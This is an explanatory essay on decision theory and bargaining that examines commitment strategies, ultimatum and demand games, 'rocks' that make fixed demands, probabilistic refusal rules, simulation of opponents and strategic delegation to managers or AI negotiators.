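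This is awkward for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and which belongs to the logical family. An agent that follows it chooses a policy before taking its observations into account, so it can refuse a blackmailer even after the demand has arrived. But the agent deduces the predictor's choice rather than observing it, and the theory only requires agents to set aside observations. The agent can't simply set aside all its deductions too, because it needs some of them to judge any policy. If it commits itself after very little thought, it has only poor beliefs to go on. Forum writers listed this as an open problem, and it was still unsolved thirteen years later.

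Soares and Fallenstein describe a formal version of this mistake, in which an updateless agent chooses its policy by searching for proofs. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some policy leads to each one, and adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. Facing the human who writes 9, it finds no proof that any policy earns more than $1, then finds a proof that writing 1 earns $1, so it writes 1.

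Suppose such an agent faces Newcomb's problem and can search proofs of any length from the standard axioms of arithmetic. The predictor can search only fairly short proofs, but it uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which can prove that the arithmetic axioms are reliable. If the box were full, the agent would find a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and would take both. If the box were empty, it would find a proof that taking both yields $1,000, find nothing better, and still take both. The predictor can prove all this quickly, so it leaves the box empty.

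If the agent and the predictor swap methods, the result reverses. The agent now has the stronger axioms and the shorter search. It can prove that the predictor will expect it to take one box exactly when it does take one box, so it takes one and gets the million. In the losing case, the agent could prove what the predictor would choose, but the proof didn't show how that choice was connected to its own.

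Some forum writers deny that the losing agent has done anything wrong. They argue that the problem stipulates that the predictor is a rock that leaves the box empty, and nobody can expect to get a million dollars from a rock. But the predictor reasons about the agent and would have filled the box for a different one. Likewise, the human in the demand game would have written 5 if they had expected the agent to insist on $5. Another objection is that an agent with so much computing power could simulate the predictor and then do the opposite of whatever it predicted, so the puzzle can't take the predictor's accuracy for granted. In the demand game, though, an agent that defied the human's expectation would only lose its $1.

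### A stone on the accelerator

An opponent that doesn't reason at all can have the same advantage. As a reader of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out, a car with a stone on the accelerator and nobody inside would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken, just as a driver with no steering wheel would. In another version of Chicken, both cars race towards a cliff and the last driver to brake wins, so the driverless car goes over the edge whatever the other driver does. A fixed course wins only when the opponent can prevent the disaster and has reason to.

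Another reader observed that someone committed to driving straight should win a game of Chicken against God, because God foresees that they won't swerve and so has to swerve. The reader concluded that God, if there is one, either refuses to play Chicken or changes the payoffs. A being whose only power was predicting very well might have no better option than to play, so its weakness would come as much from its lack of alternatives as from its foresight.

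Drivers who panic, react slowly or judge distances badly have a little of the stone's advantage, even though, unlike the stone, they would prefer to survive. The advantage is much harder to acquire on purpose, because a driver who tries to become stupid in order to win faces the same problems as anyone else who makes a commitment, including the risk that the other driver doesn't notice or has done the same.

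### The rock with $9 painted on it

Christopher King built an argument about rationality from examples of this kind in *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*. King starts from the slogan that rationality means winning, so the more rational of two agents is the one that does better at a given problem. King then compares how well different players would do in the demand game against an agent that follows logical decision theory (LDT). The stake is $10, and each player must demand a whole number of dollars, with a minimum of $1.

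In King's view, a causal agent does badly against a logical agent, which demands $9 and leaves it $1. A second logical agent does better, but two of them can't average more than $5 each, however they reason, because they are alike and have only $10 between them. A rock with $9 painted on it gets $9, because the logical agent can see that its best choice is $1. By the standard of winning, the rock is more rational than logical decision theory in this problem. King adds that this works only for a natural rock, because the logical agent would refuse to yield to a rock that somebody had made for the purpose.

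One might hope to find a better theory that doesn't lose to rocks. King argues that this is impossible. Take any agent at all, and call it X. When X meets a $9 rock, there are two possibilities:

- X always demands $1. Then consider the problem of playing against X. A copy of X averages at most $5 in that problem, while a $9 rock gets $9.
- X sometimes demands more than $1. Then consider the problem of playing against a $9 rock. X gets nothing whenever it asks for more than $1, so it averages less than $1, while a rock with $1 painted on it always gets $1.

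Either way, some rock outperforms X at some problem, and having X respond randomly doesn't prevent this. Suppose X yields to a $9 demand slightly less than five times in nine. Anyone who demands $9 then averages a little under $5, which removes the incentive to make the demand. But against a rock that always demands $9, X averages about 55 cents, while a rock that always demands $1 would get $1.

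The proof is sound, but it compares X with a different rock in each case, and neither rock does well across opponents. The table shows what each player on the left earns against each opponent at the top. The "best responder" identifies its opponent and makes the most profitable demand. Two best responders take $5 each.

| Player | Against a best responder | Against a $9 rock | Against a $5 rock | Against a $1 rock | Average |
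|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best responder | $5 | $1 | $5 | $9 | $5.00 |
| $9 rock | $9 | $0 | $0 | $9 | $4.50 |
| $5 rock | $5 | $0 | $5 | $5 | $3.75 |
| $1 rock | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1.00 |

The $9 rock earns more than the best responder only when the opponent is a best responder. If all four opponents are equally common, the best responder earns more on average. In a population of only best responders and $9 rocks, the rocks earn more as long as best responders make up over a fifth of the total. If the more successful type keeps spreading, the population settles at four rocks for every best responder, and both types average $1.80. Like the extorters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the rocks do worse as they become common because they meet each other more often.

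Another of King's readers objected that the example falls outside what Arbital calls the fair problem class, in which an agent's payoff depends only on what it does or would do, and not on the algorithm that leads it there. An opponent that yields to natural rocks and to nobody else breaks this rule. The reader compared it to a game that pays $100 to anyone who has never used logical decision theory and nothing to anyone who has. King replied that playing against a copy of oneself is a reasonable problem, and that if games against logical agents are unfair, logical agents should not count as fair agents either. King compared calling logical decision theory the best in the fair class to calling a hare the best racer in a race for tortoises only.

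Others found the conclusion true but unsurprising. In the discussion of *Identity and quining in UDT*, a participant had already remarked that every decision algorithm must lose at some problem, because a powerful enough predictor could design one to defeat it. King thinks the example adds to this because many people believed that an agent following logical decision theory could never regret doing so, since it could always imitate whatever agent the situation favoured. Imitation fails in King's game because the opponent can tell a natural rock from an imitator and punishes the imitator. King still suspects that logical decision theory is the best theory so far, and concludes that rationality must mean something other than winning at every problem.

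### Does a rock win anything?

Another reader compared calling the rock more rational in this one case to calling it rational to buy a particular lottery ticket because it won. King answered that luck isn't involved, because the logical agent knows what the game is and who its opponent is. The reply was that this assumption is odd, because if the opponent really is a rock, it gains nothing by "winning", and nothing can be more or less rational than a thing without preferences. If somebody painted the rock and put it there, that person is the opponent.

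King's answer explains why the logical agent demands only $1, but it doesn't show that the rock gained anything or that the agent lost anything. The agent could get at most $1 when facing a natural rock, and it got that much. Similarly, someone who finds a dollar under a boulder hasn't lost $4 to the boulder, since nobody was ever going to split $10 with them.

The general argument still holds, because it only counts the dollars each seat receives. King asks what X would have earned in the rock's place, and X does want the money. The complaint about preferences is a good objection to calling the rock "rational", but a weak one to the claim that X would earn more if it had been built to demand $9. The complaint also doesn't apply to the original game, because the human who writes 9 wants the money and gets it.

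There was a similar dispute over the stone on the accelerator. One reader said the stone has an advantage because it has nothing to lose, not because it is stupid. Another replied that the stone could equally be described as wanting to win but being unable to do anything about it, since it would behave the same way. Critics of that description pointed out that it makes winning trivial, because gravity would then "win" whenever someone decided not to jump off a roof. The driver of the other car has to swerve under either description.

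It is also unclear what it would mean for a rock to choose well. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", where "High" would earn 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. Their proof-searching theory may identify "Medium" as the program's best choice. Since the program provably never outputs "Medium", the statement "if it outputs 'Medium', it earns 3" counts as true in ordinary logic, where anything follows from a false assumption. They leave open how complex a program has to be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is one.

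### When the ability to simulate hurts its owner

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study the predictor's difficulty more generally in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. They analyse games in which one player may pay a fee to simulate the other and learn exactly what the other will do. They assume that the simulator then always makes a best response. The following game shows that simulation can hurt the simulator even when it is free and optional. The simulator's score comes first in each cell.

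| | Other player picks Left | Other player picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator picks Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator picks Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better with Left whatever the simulator picks. The simulator therefore picks Down and scores 2, and the other player scores 1. But if the other player expects to be simulated, it expects the simulator to answer Left with Down, which gives the other player 1, and Right with Up, which gives it 2. The other player therefore picks Right, and the simulator's score falls to 1.

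The simulator could still do well if both players expected it not to look. But that outcome is fragile, because even a tiny chance that the other player will pick Right makes a free look worth taking. If someone paid the simulator to look, it would always look, and the good outcome would disappear.

In Chicken, if one driver is paid to simulate the other, the only outcome left is that the simulator swerves and the other drives straight on. The simulator is worse off if it would otherwise have won. It is also worse off if both drivers would otherwise have chosen at random, because the other driver would then have swerved some of the time. Simulation can help the simulator in Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different venues. If both would otherwise have picked a venue at random and often missed each other, the simulator does better by following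 the other person to their favourite. The predictor that ends up with $1 does worse than it would under an even split, but better than if both players had written 9.

The ability to simulate an opponent can hurt its owner only when the players have something to gain together. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it never does so in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In other games, it can hurt both players. In one of their examples, two people could start a business that would earn each of them 100, but the money would be kept in an account that one of them protects with a four-letter password. If the partner can easily simulate that person's choice of password, the partner will steal the money. The person foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns anything.

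If the only obstacle to a deal is that one player can't trust the other, both can benefit when the first can cheaply simulate the second. Kovařík and colleagues describe an investor considering whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000. Honest management would earn the investor and the company $25,000 each, but the company could have the AI steal everything. The investor expects theft, so she doesn't invest. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do, there is an equilibrium in which she checks five times in six and the company cheats only 7% of the time. She then gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

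This benefit disappears in the basic trust game if the investor can learn only how likely the AI is to cheat. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar game in which honest dealing earns each side $20,000 and a theft moves $100,000 from the investor to the company. Once she has checked, she does best to trust any AI that is honest more than five times in six. The company therefore has reason to make the AI barely more honest than that, and her average gain is then too small to cover the cost of checking. So she doesn't check, and she declines to invest, as before. Like the human who writes 9, the company offers its opponent the least that a best responder will accept.

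She does better if she has a good alternative. Suppose she can also trust the AI partially, for instance by using safer banks in a place with higher taxes, so that honesty earns each side $10,000 and a theft moves only $25,000. If the AI were honest less than about 88% of the time, she would switch to partial trust, which is worse for the company. The company therefore keeps the AI at about that level, where full trust earns her nearly $5,900 on average before the cost of checking. When checking is cheap enough, both sides profit. Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether simulation creates an outcome better for both players in a given game is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every game.

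All these results assume that the simulator makes a best response to whatever it learns. The 2023 paper notes that this assumption rules out threats the simulator would rather not carry out and limits how widely the results apply. Programs that don't simply make a best response can benefit from seeing more. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma with full or partial information about each other's code. In their experiments, programs that could learn more about each other cooperated more. One program they analysed cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two copies of it cooperate, but a program that always defects against it gets only the payoff for mutual defection.

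## If someone built the agent, who is the opponent?

King's $9 rock could not use the money it won. Suppose a person paints the number on the rock, puts it in the proposer's place and keeps whatever it earns. The responder still has to choose between $1 and nothing, and arguing with the rock is still pointless, but the rock is now there because that person expected to make money from it.

### Refusing a decision already made

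Lee asserted that anyone who deals with a made agent is dealing with its maker, but gave almost no argument for this. Nesov supplies one in an exchange with Lee in *All of Vladimir_Nesov's Comments + Replies*. Nesov argues that someone who refuses an unfair offer in the ultimatum game is punishing the earlier decision to be unfair, whether or not what remains after that decision can still decide anything. If a player turns into a rock, the responder's opponent is the player's decision to become one, even though the responder sees only a rock.

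A refusal today can affect a decision made yesterday only if somebody predicted it, as in counterfactual blackmail. A maker choosing whether to build a $9 rock has to estimate how much it would earn. The rock earns $9 from a responder who takes $1 but nothing from one who refuses, and with a responder who refuses, the maker does better to come in person and offer an even split.

A responder who does meet a made rock and refuses it loses $1. Nesov answers that this is only one possible outcome, and that a policy of refusing makes it less likely. The policy's expected cost is therefore smaller than it looks to a responder already facing the rock. If makers misjudge a refuser one time in ten and send a rock, the refuser still averages $4.50, while someone who always yields to rocks averages $1.

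Lee offered a different defence in the comments under *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*. Lee conceded that rocks with ultimatums win in theory, but thought that no powerful intelligent being could turn itself into a rock convincingly enough for others to know about it before fixing their own demands. Real agents come out of long, complicated processes such as evolution, so an opponent can easily avoid simulating them until it has committed itself. This defence works only for responders who have not yet looked at the rock, while Nesov's also covers those who have. Lee later thought that Nesov's account might be better. At first it had seemed impossible to Lee that a refusal could influence makers with simpler minds than the refuser's, but Lee came to think that such makers might be able to imagine some of the simpler algorithms behind the refuser's decisions.

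A maker might try to hide where the rock came from. This works only if responders believe that unfair players didn't plant most rocks, and Nesov argues that it stops working as more makers do it. If unfair players had planted most of the rocks in ultimatum games and hidden their involvement, responders would come to suspect every rock and refuse them all.

### Who sent the rock?

A reader of Samin's post on giving in to threats reached much the same conclusion by asking whether any agent benefits if you give in. An agent that turns itself into a rock for one encounter and benefits afterwards is still an agent, and if it sends a minion instead, the sender is the agent that matters.

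Another participant thought that companies already use minions in this way. They employ customer service staff who have no authority to discuss terms and keep their jobs by sending aggrieved customers away with nothing and never passing a call to a superior. Someone replied that a clever agent does not need to split itself up like this, because it can decide as a negotiator with restricted authority would. If customers treat a clerk's refusal exactly as they would treat the owner's, the company gains no bargaining power by hiring the clerk.

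Asking who benefits doesn't always identify the right party. The owner of a tow truck benefits when a landslide blocks the road, but refusing to pay for a tow won't prevent landslides. Conversely, if an agent's only goal is to make you pay, and it permanently disables itself to achieve that, nobody is left to benefit. The reader who proposed the test classed such an agent as either somebody's minion or a natural feature of a hostile universe. But the agent disabled itself because it expected you to pay, so a known policy of refusing could have discouraged it. A better test is whether anyone's decision depended on expecting you to yield.

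According to Samin, an agent that follows logical decision theory swerves for a natural boulder, which rolls downhill because of simple physics, but not for a boulder that somebody made, or became, in order to influence how others respond. Samin thinks this holds even if the person who became a boulder only expected agents in general to swerve and never thought about logical agents in particular. In Samin's view, the agent also pays its rent, because the landlord would evict a non-paying tenant to let the flat to someone who would pay. This assumes that nobody has altered the landlord to make the situation look this way.

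The condition is there because a maker can shape what an agent wants as well as what it does. Someone who builds a machine that enjoys breaking windows has turned "pay or I break your windows" from a threat into a warning, in Parfit's sense of those words. A contributor to the forum debate about the drowning child noticed that anyone bargaining with them had an incentive to become slightly sadistic, so that threats would look like offers. The contributor's answer was to assume that such people would have changed themselves only if they expected it to work. Nesov likewise treats turning into a rock like turning into a "utility monster", a being that gets far more satisfaction from resources than anyone else. In both cases the responder should judge the decision to change.

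This also limits what anyone can learn from King's example. King's proof shows that an agent in the rock's position would have earned more by being a natural rock, but as one of King's readers pointed out, a developer cannot choose to build a natural rock. A developer who builds a $9 rock because natural ones do so well has built an artificial one, and a logical agent would refuse it often enough to keep the rock's average earnings below $5.

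### Looking like a boulder

Samin's post advises readers to refuse any threat from an agent whose payoffs they know nothing about. One objection is that people swerve for boulders and charging animals, and a driver knows nothing about a boulder's payoffs. The reader who raised these cases concluded that agents have an incentive to look like part of nature, or to avoid modelling other agents in any detail.

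Samin replied that the right response depends on whether swerving brings more boulders. If it doesn't, the driver should swerve, and it is not clear that this counts as giving in. To the extent that swerving does bring more boulders, the driver should hold course. For a case where some agents could turn themselves into animals indistinguishable from real ones, Samin suggested sometimes using an "anti-animal gun" to put the animal to sleep. Samin explained what the driver needs to know but not how to find it out. The reader who proposed asking who benefits treated the uncertainty as part of the game, and suspected that a cleverer agent could probably fool you.

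Threateners can also disguise their motives. Suppose bandits demand grain from farmers. If the bandits would be just as happy to kill the farmers and take everything, they are giving a warning, and farmers who ignore it will die. Bandits who would rather not fight therefore have good reason to pretend that they are willing to. The farmers cannot simply refuse all threats, because they first have to guess which demands are threats.

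The line between natural and made things is also less sharp than the examples suggest. One forum contributor pointed to poison arrow frogs, whose poison presumably takes resources to produce and is useful only because it makes the frogs worse to eat. Nobody planned the poison, but it would have had no value as a deterrent if predators had always eaten the frogs regardless, so the predators' readiness to be deterred helped to produce it. But a single bird that refuses to be deterred gets sick without noticeably affecting how the frogs evolve.

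### Punishing the decision to become a rock

An extorter can use the same reasoning as the person refusing. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes an argument by Yudkowsky about a prisoner's dilemma with a third move, Nuke, which gives both players −100. Each player is a program that can read the other's code. A program can threaten to play Nuke unless a naive opponent cooperates, then defect itself. It has no reason to threaten a rock that always defects. Yudkowsky concludes that a rational agent should be built to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but not to respond to threats. If it would otherwise do worse than a rock, it should behave like one. The exception is an opponent willing to accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding.

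In the same post, someone who claims to be that opponent replies that they nuke the occasional defecting rock to show other victims that turning into rocks will gain them nothing. This extorter punishes the decision to become unresponsive, just as Nesov's responder punishes the decision to become unfair.

The extorter loses a lot by keeping victims in line this way. Under the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, nuking a rock leaves the extorter with −100 points instead of the 1 point from mutual defection, a loss of 101. A victim who submits gives the extorter 5 points, 4 more than mutual defection. For this to be worthwhile, each rock destroyed must therefore keep at least 26 other victims submitting who would otherwise have defected. An extorter with thousands of potential victims might well meet that condition. The inheritance argument doesn't settle which side should then back down, since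 each is making an example of the other's earlier choice. Critics of refusal policies make the same point when they say that such policies assume an opponent who will yield.

### Refusing just often enough

Refusing every unfair demand can discourage makers, but if two honest players with different ideas of fairness both refuse this way, they end up with nothing. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed accepting a bargain you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the one you consider fair.

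Yudkowsky's example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which 12 points each is the fair result and 8 each is what the players get if they never cooperate. The other player offers a deal worth 9 to you and 14 to them. If you accept, everyone who can read your code will offer you the same deal. But you can safely accept a deal worth 10 to you and 11 to them. You get more than the 8 you would get with no deal, and they get less than the 12 they would get from the fair deal, so they have gained nothing by asking for more than their share.

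In the ultimatum game, the responder can get a similar result by accepting at random. Yudkowsky later described the method in a story in which children use it to divide twelve sweets. If the even split is fair and the other side demands d dollars out of 10, where d is more than 5, the responder accepts with probability just under 5/d. The demand then earns just under d × 5/d = $5 on average, however large it is. The table gives the limiting values.

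| Demand | Left for the responder | Chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $4 | 83.3% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $7 | $3 | 71.4% | $5.00 | $2.14 |
| $8 | $2 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | $1 | 55.6% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

The chance has to be slightly below these figures, because at exactly 5/9 a maker would earn the same from a $9 rock as from an even split, and would have no reason to prefer the even split. Readers of the 2013 post discussed a similar problem after one of them proposed a scheme in which players lose nothing by making unfair demands. Another objected that this gives no protection against "pirates", agents that choose whatever is worse for the other player when their own payoff is the same either way. Even a tiny penalty is enough to deter them. Yudkowsky's fictional children reduce the chance a little further as the demand grows,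 so that larger demands earn less than smaller ones.

Under this rule, the chance of acceptance depends only on the number demanded, so there is no reason to build a rock. A person who asks for $9, a clerk with orders to ask for $9 and a stone with $9 painted on it each get just under $5 on average. Samin says the responder should treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other player and ignore whatever is going on inside it. A maker who knows the rule can't do better than the even split by making an agent simpler, more stubborn or less able to hear the answer.

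Other rules discourage unfair demands but waste more money. A responder who rejects everything under $5 gets nothing from a rock. One reader suggested accepting each offer with a probability equal to the fraction of the money offered, so an offer of $4 succeeds 40% of the time. The proposer then does best by offering half, but the responder averages only $1.60 from an offer of $4, compared with $3.33 under Yudkowsky's rule.

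People already do something like this, though they refuse more often than they need to. *Ultimatum Game*, a reference page by Yudkowsky, lists acceptance rates from one experiment. The last column below is each rate multiplied by what the proposer would keep.

| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Acceptance by people | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
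| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

Against these responders, a $9 rock would earn much less than a fair proposer. People who score well on a test of whether they stop to check their first intuition accept low offers more often. As best Yudkowsky could read from a graph, they accept $4 about 92% of the time, so a proposer earns about $5.52 on average by offering $4 and about $4.95 by offering an even split. A proposer can therefore exploit them slightly by being a little unfair, but a $9 rock can't. The same page reports that people accept $2 far more often when the rules prevent the proposer from offering more, which suggests that they care about the proposer's choice as well as the amount.

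Players can apply the method to other games once they have some idea of the fair result. In Samin's version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 points in a crash. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 5 and the second loses 1. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each averages 2. Against a driver who has committed to going straight, Samin recommends swerving 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 1.85, less than from the coin toss. The other driver loses about 4 points on average, compared with 1 for always swerving and 100 for never swerving.

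The rule needs to be final and known in advance. *Probabilistic Negotiation* recommends publishing the whole schedule of probabilities so the other side can work out its own best offer. A second offer would spoil the incentives. A proposer who could ask for $9, get it five times in nine, and otherwise fall back on an even split would average $7.22. Samin suggests turning down all opening offers from anyone who might improve them, and using the random rule only on their final offer. This is awkward when somebody returns with a better offer for an honest reason, such as having learned that the goods are worth more. A rock never makes a second offer, but its maker might make one by sending another rock.

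The 2013 post also warns that the penalty must take account of the other side's alternatives. Suppose a buyer insists on an unfairly low price, and the seller agrees but sells only half the usual quantity, so that the buyer gains less than from a fair deal. This fails if the buyer can buy the other half next door at the same low price. Similarly, refusing a rock doesn't hurt a maker who can take the same $10 to somebody else.

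### Meeting rocks of unknown origin

The probabilistic rule costs the responder money whenever the rock really is natural. Whether it is worth using depends on how many rocks have makers who would have behaved differently. The following example is an original illustration and does not come from the forum debate. It makes these assumptions:

- Each meeting is over a fresh $10, there is only one offer, and you want the highest average income.
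- Every rock demands $9, and you can't tell natural rocks from made ones.
- A fraction m of your meetings trace back to makers who learn your policy correctly before they act. They care only about money, and a rock costs them nothing. They send a $9 rock if it would average more than $5, and otherwise offer you an even split, which you accept.
- All your other meetings are with natural rocks, which turn up whatever your policy is.
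- Your policy doesn't change m.

If you always yield, the makers all send rocks, and you get $1 in every meeting. If you accept with probability just under 5/9, the makers all offer an even split. You then get $5 in a fraction m of your meetings and an average of 5/9 of a dollar in the rest, which comes to

5m + (5/9)(1 − m).

This is more than $1 when m is above one tenth.

| Share of meetings that trace to makers (m) | Always yield | Accept 5/9 of the time | Always refuse rocks |
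|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | $0.56 | $0.00 |
| 5% | $1.00 | $0.78 | $0.25 |
| 10% | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 25% | $1.00 | $1.67 | $1.25 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2.78 | $2.50 |

The threshold is low because the rule costs you only 44 cents on average when you meet a natural rock, but gains you $4 when a maker offers an even split instead of sending a rock. For rocks that demand $8, $7 or $6, the thresholds are 20%, 30% and 40%. The rule pays once m exceeds the fraction of the money that the rock leaves you, so the rocks that demand the most are the hardest to disguise. This quantifies Nesov's argument about concealment, since makers can hide $9 rocks among natural ones only while makers account for less than a tenth of the meetings.

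The result depends heavily on what the makers do instead. If they respond to your policy by taking their $10 to somebody else, you get nothing from them, and your average is (5/9)(1 − m). This is always less than $1, so refusing is never better than accepting. The result also depends on the makers being able to learn your policy. A rock built before anyone could predict you counts as a natural rock, because your refusal comes too late to affect the decision to build it.

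The numbers are very different for threats, because refusing can cost far more than paying. Suppose you meet machines that destroy $10,000 of your money, as Alice's button would have done to Bob, unless you pay them $1,000. Some are malfunctioning equipment that nobody intended as a threat. The rest, a share m, belong to makers who would leave you alone if they knew that you never paid. Always paying costs you $1,000 per meeting, and never paying costs an average of $10,000(1 − m), so never paying is better only if m is above 90%. If pressing the button costs the makers $500, as it did Alice, you can pay just under a third of the time and still deter them, but this lowers the threshold only to about 86%.

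The driver's problem is more extreme. If swerving does $100 of damage to the car and a collision would cost $1 million, never swerving saves money only if more than 99.99% of boulders come from people who would not push them at a driver known never to swerve. The driver should therefore swerve even if most boulders are deliberate. This supports the worry about agents that disguise themselves as natural hazards. An extorter who threatens great harm, asks for little and can make the threat look like an accident may keep succeeding long after its targets have become suspicious.

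Reliably knowing where things come from would help in both cases. If you could recognise natural $9 rocks, and the makers knew it, you could take $1 from every natural rock and still get even splits from the makers. With m at one tenth, your average would rise from $1.00 to $1.40. If half of Alice's machines were accidents and half were extortion, you would pay only for the accidents, and your average loss would fall from $1,000 to $500.

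## When does it pay to send a simpler agent in your place?

Someone who sends a $9 rock hopes to earn more than they would by bargaining in person. Economists study this as strategic delegation, in which one party hands a decision to somebody with less freedom or different aims because of how the other side will react. The makers in this work are mostly buyers, company owners and governments, and their agents are brokers, managers and negotiators.

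### A buyer who cannot go higher

Schelling imagined a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. A seller who knows that value has little reason to believe he would walk away from a price of $17,000. A board of directors can do better by sending an agent authorized to pay at most $16,000, and then being unable to meet again for several months. If the seller knows all this, she can take $16,000 or keep the house. A buyer acting alone could get the same result from an enforceable bet that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, because any higher price would then cost him over $21,000.

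In these cases the agent's orders make its position credible, but only if the seller knows that nobody can change them in time. An agent's own interests can also make its position credible. In Schelling's example, a car insurance company that threatens to sue over an accident is more convincing than a private citizen, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. Union officials sometimes create such interests for themselves. If they persuade their members that any negotiator who accepts less than $2 is incompetent, the management knows that they would risk their jobs by settling for $1.60.

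Sending a simpler agent gives up flexibility for nothing if the seller never learns the agent's limits. And if the seller has already committed to accepting no less than $19,000, sending an agent who can't go above $16,000 guarantees that there will be no sale.

### An owner who hires an aggressive manager

In the 1980s economists worked out how much an owner could gain by delegating when two firms compete. John Vickers introduced the simplest model in 1985, and Lambertini's *Delegation and Cartel Stability* restates and extends it.

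Suppose two firms sell the same product and choose their outputs at the same time. The price is 12 − Q, where Q is their total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. Likewise, firm 2 earns the most when q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2. Each output is a best response to the other only when both firms produce 4, so the price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

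Now the owner of firm 1 hires a manager and rewards her for profit plus a bonus of θ (theta) for each unit sold. The owner can set her basic salary so that she costs no more than any other manager, so the sums below ignore her pay. Her best output is (12 + θ − q₂)/2, which is higher than the owner's would be. Firm 2 sees the contract, expects the extra output and cuts back. Solving the two rules together gives

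q₁ = 4 + 2θ/3, q₂ = 4 − θ/3 and a price of 4 − θ/3.

Firm 1's profit is therefore (4 + 2θ/3)(4 − θ/3), or 16 + 4θ/3 − 2θ²/9. It peaks at 18 when θ is 3, and Firm 2 then earns only 9.

Firm 2's owner can hire a manager too. With bonuses θ₁ and θ₂, firm 1 earns (12 + 2θ₁ − θ₂)(12 − θ₁ − θ₂)/9, so its owner's best bonus is (12 − θ₂)/4. Firm 2's owner follows the same rule, so each bonus is the best response to the other when both are 2.4.

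| Who hires a manager | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Only the owner of firm 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Both owners | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

The owner profits from hiring the manager only because firm 2 has cut its output from 4 to 3. The manager isn't better than the owner at running the firm. When firm 2 produces 3, firm 1 would earn most by producing 4.5, but she produces 6. Each owner does better to hire a manager whatever the other does. For example, if the rival's manager has a bonus of 2.4, an owner earns 11.52 by hiring and 10.24 by not hiring. Yet both owners would prefer that neither hired, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

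Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) reaches the same result with managers whose pay depends on a mixture of profit and sales revenue. This works only if production has a cost, because otherwise revenue and profit are the same. If the price is 15 − Q and each unit costs 3 to make, each owner puts a weight of one fifth on profit and four fifths on revenue, and the outputs and profits match those in the table. Owners distort their managers' incentives less as more firms enter the market. An owner with no competitors wouldn't distort them, because it has no rivals to influence.

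An aggressive manager is the right choice only because firm 2 responds to higher output by producing less. When firms with somewhat different products compete on price, a firm usually responds to a rival's price increase by raising its own price, so each owner wants a manager who is less aggressive than the owner. Suppose each firm sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r its rival's, and costs are again zero. Owners who set prices themselves charge 4 and earn 32 each. If each hires a manager who treats every unit sold as costing about 0.55, the price rises to 4.36 and each firm earns 33.3, so both owners gain from delegation at their customers' expense.

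Even in the first market, aggressive managers may help the owners indirectly. The two firms would earn the most in total by producing 3 each, for a profit of 18 each. If they compete repeatedly, they may keep to this without a contract, because a firm that cheats once faces ordinary competition from then on. By Lambertini's formula, two owners without managers can sustain the arrangement only if they value the next period's profit at 53% or more of this period's. With managers on a bonus of 2.4, the threshold falls to 11%. The managers make ordinary competition less profitable, and they also reduce the gain from cheating, because a manager who cheats overproduces.

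The choice of an AI agent can have the same structure. Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* gives an invented example in which two parties each choose a model to negotiate a contract. Both can have a strong, costly model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices and improves its share. Each party's best choice is the cheap model, and the second party adds the tool. They end up with 3.90 each, although strong models and no tool would have given them 3.91 and 4.23. The simpler agent is attractive here because it costs less, and it has no advantage in commitment.

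### A rival who doesn't retreat

All these gains depend on the other side making a best response to whichever agent it meets. Fershtman and Judd consider the case where firm 2's owner orders a manager to produce 4 whatever firm 1 does. Firm 1 can no longer get firm 2 to produce less, so its owner does best to produce 4 as well, and both firms earn 16. If firm 1's owner has already hired the manager with a bonus of 3, that manager produces 5.5, the price falls to 2.5, and firm 1 earns 13.75.

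This order has much the same effect as the policy of responding to a demand in the same way whoever makes it, since in both cases the maker gains nothing by sending a more stubborn agent. But firm 2 loses less from the order than a responder usually loses from a refusal. With the order in place, it earns 10 against the aggressive manager, compared with 9 if it retreats, because she can see the order and restrains herself a little.

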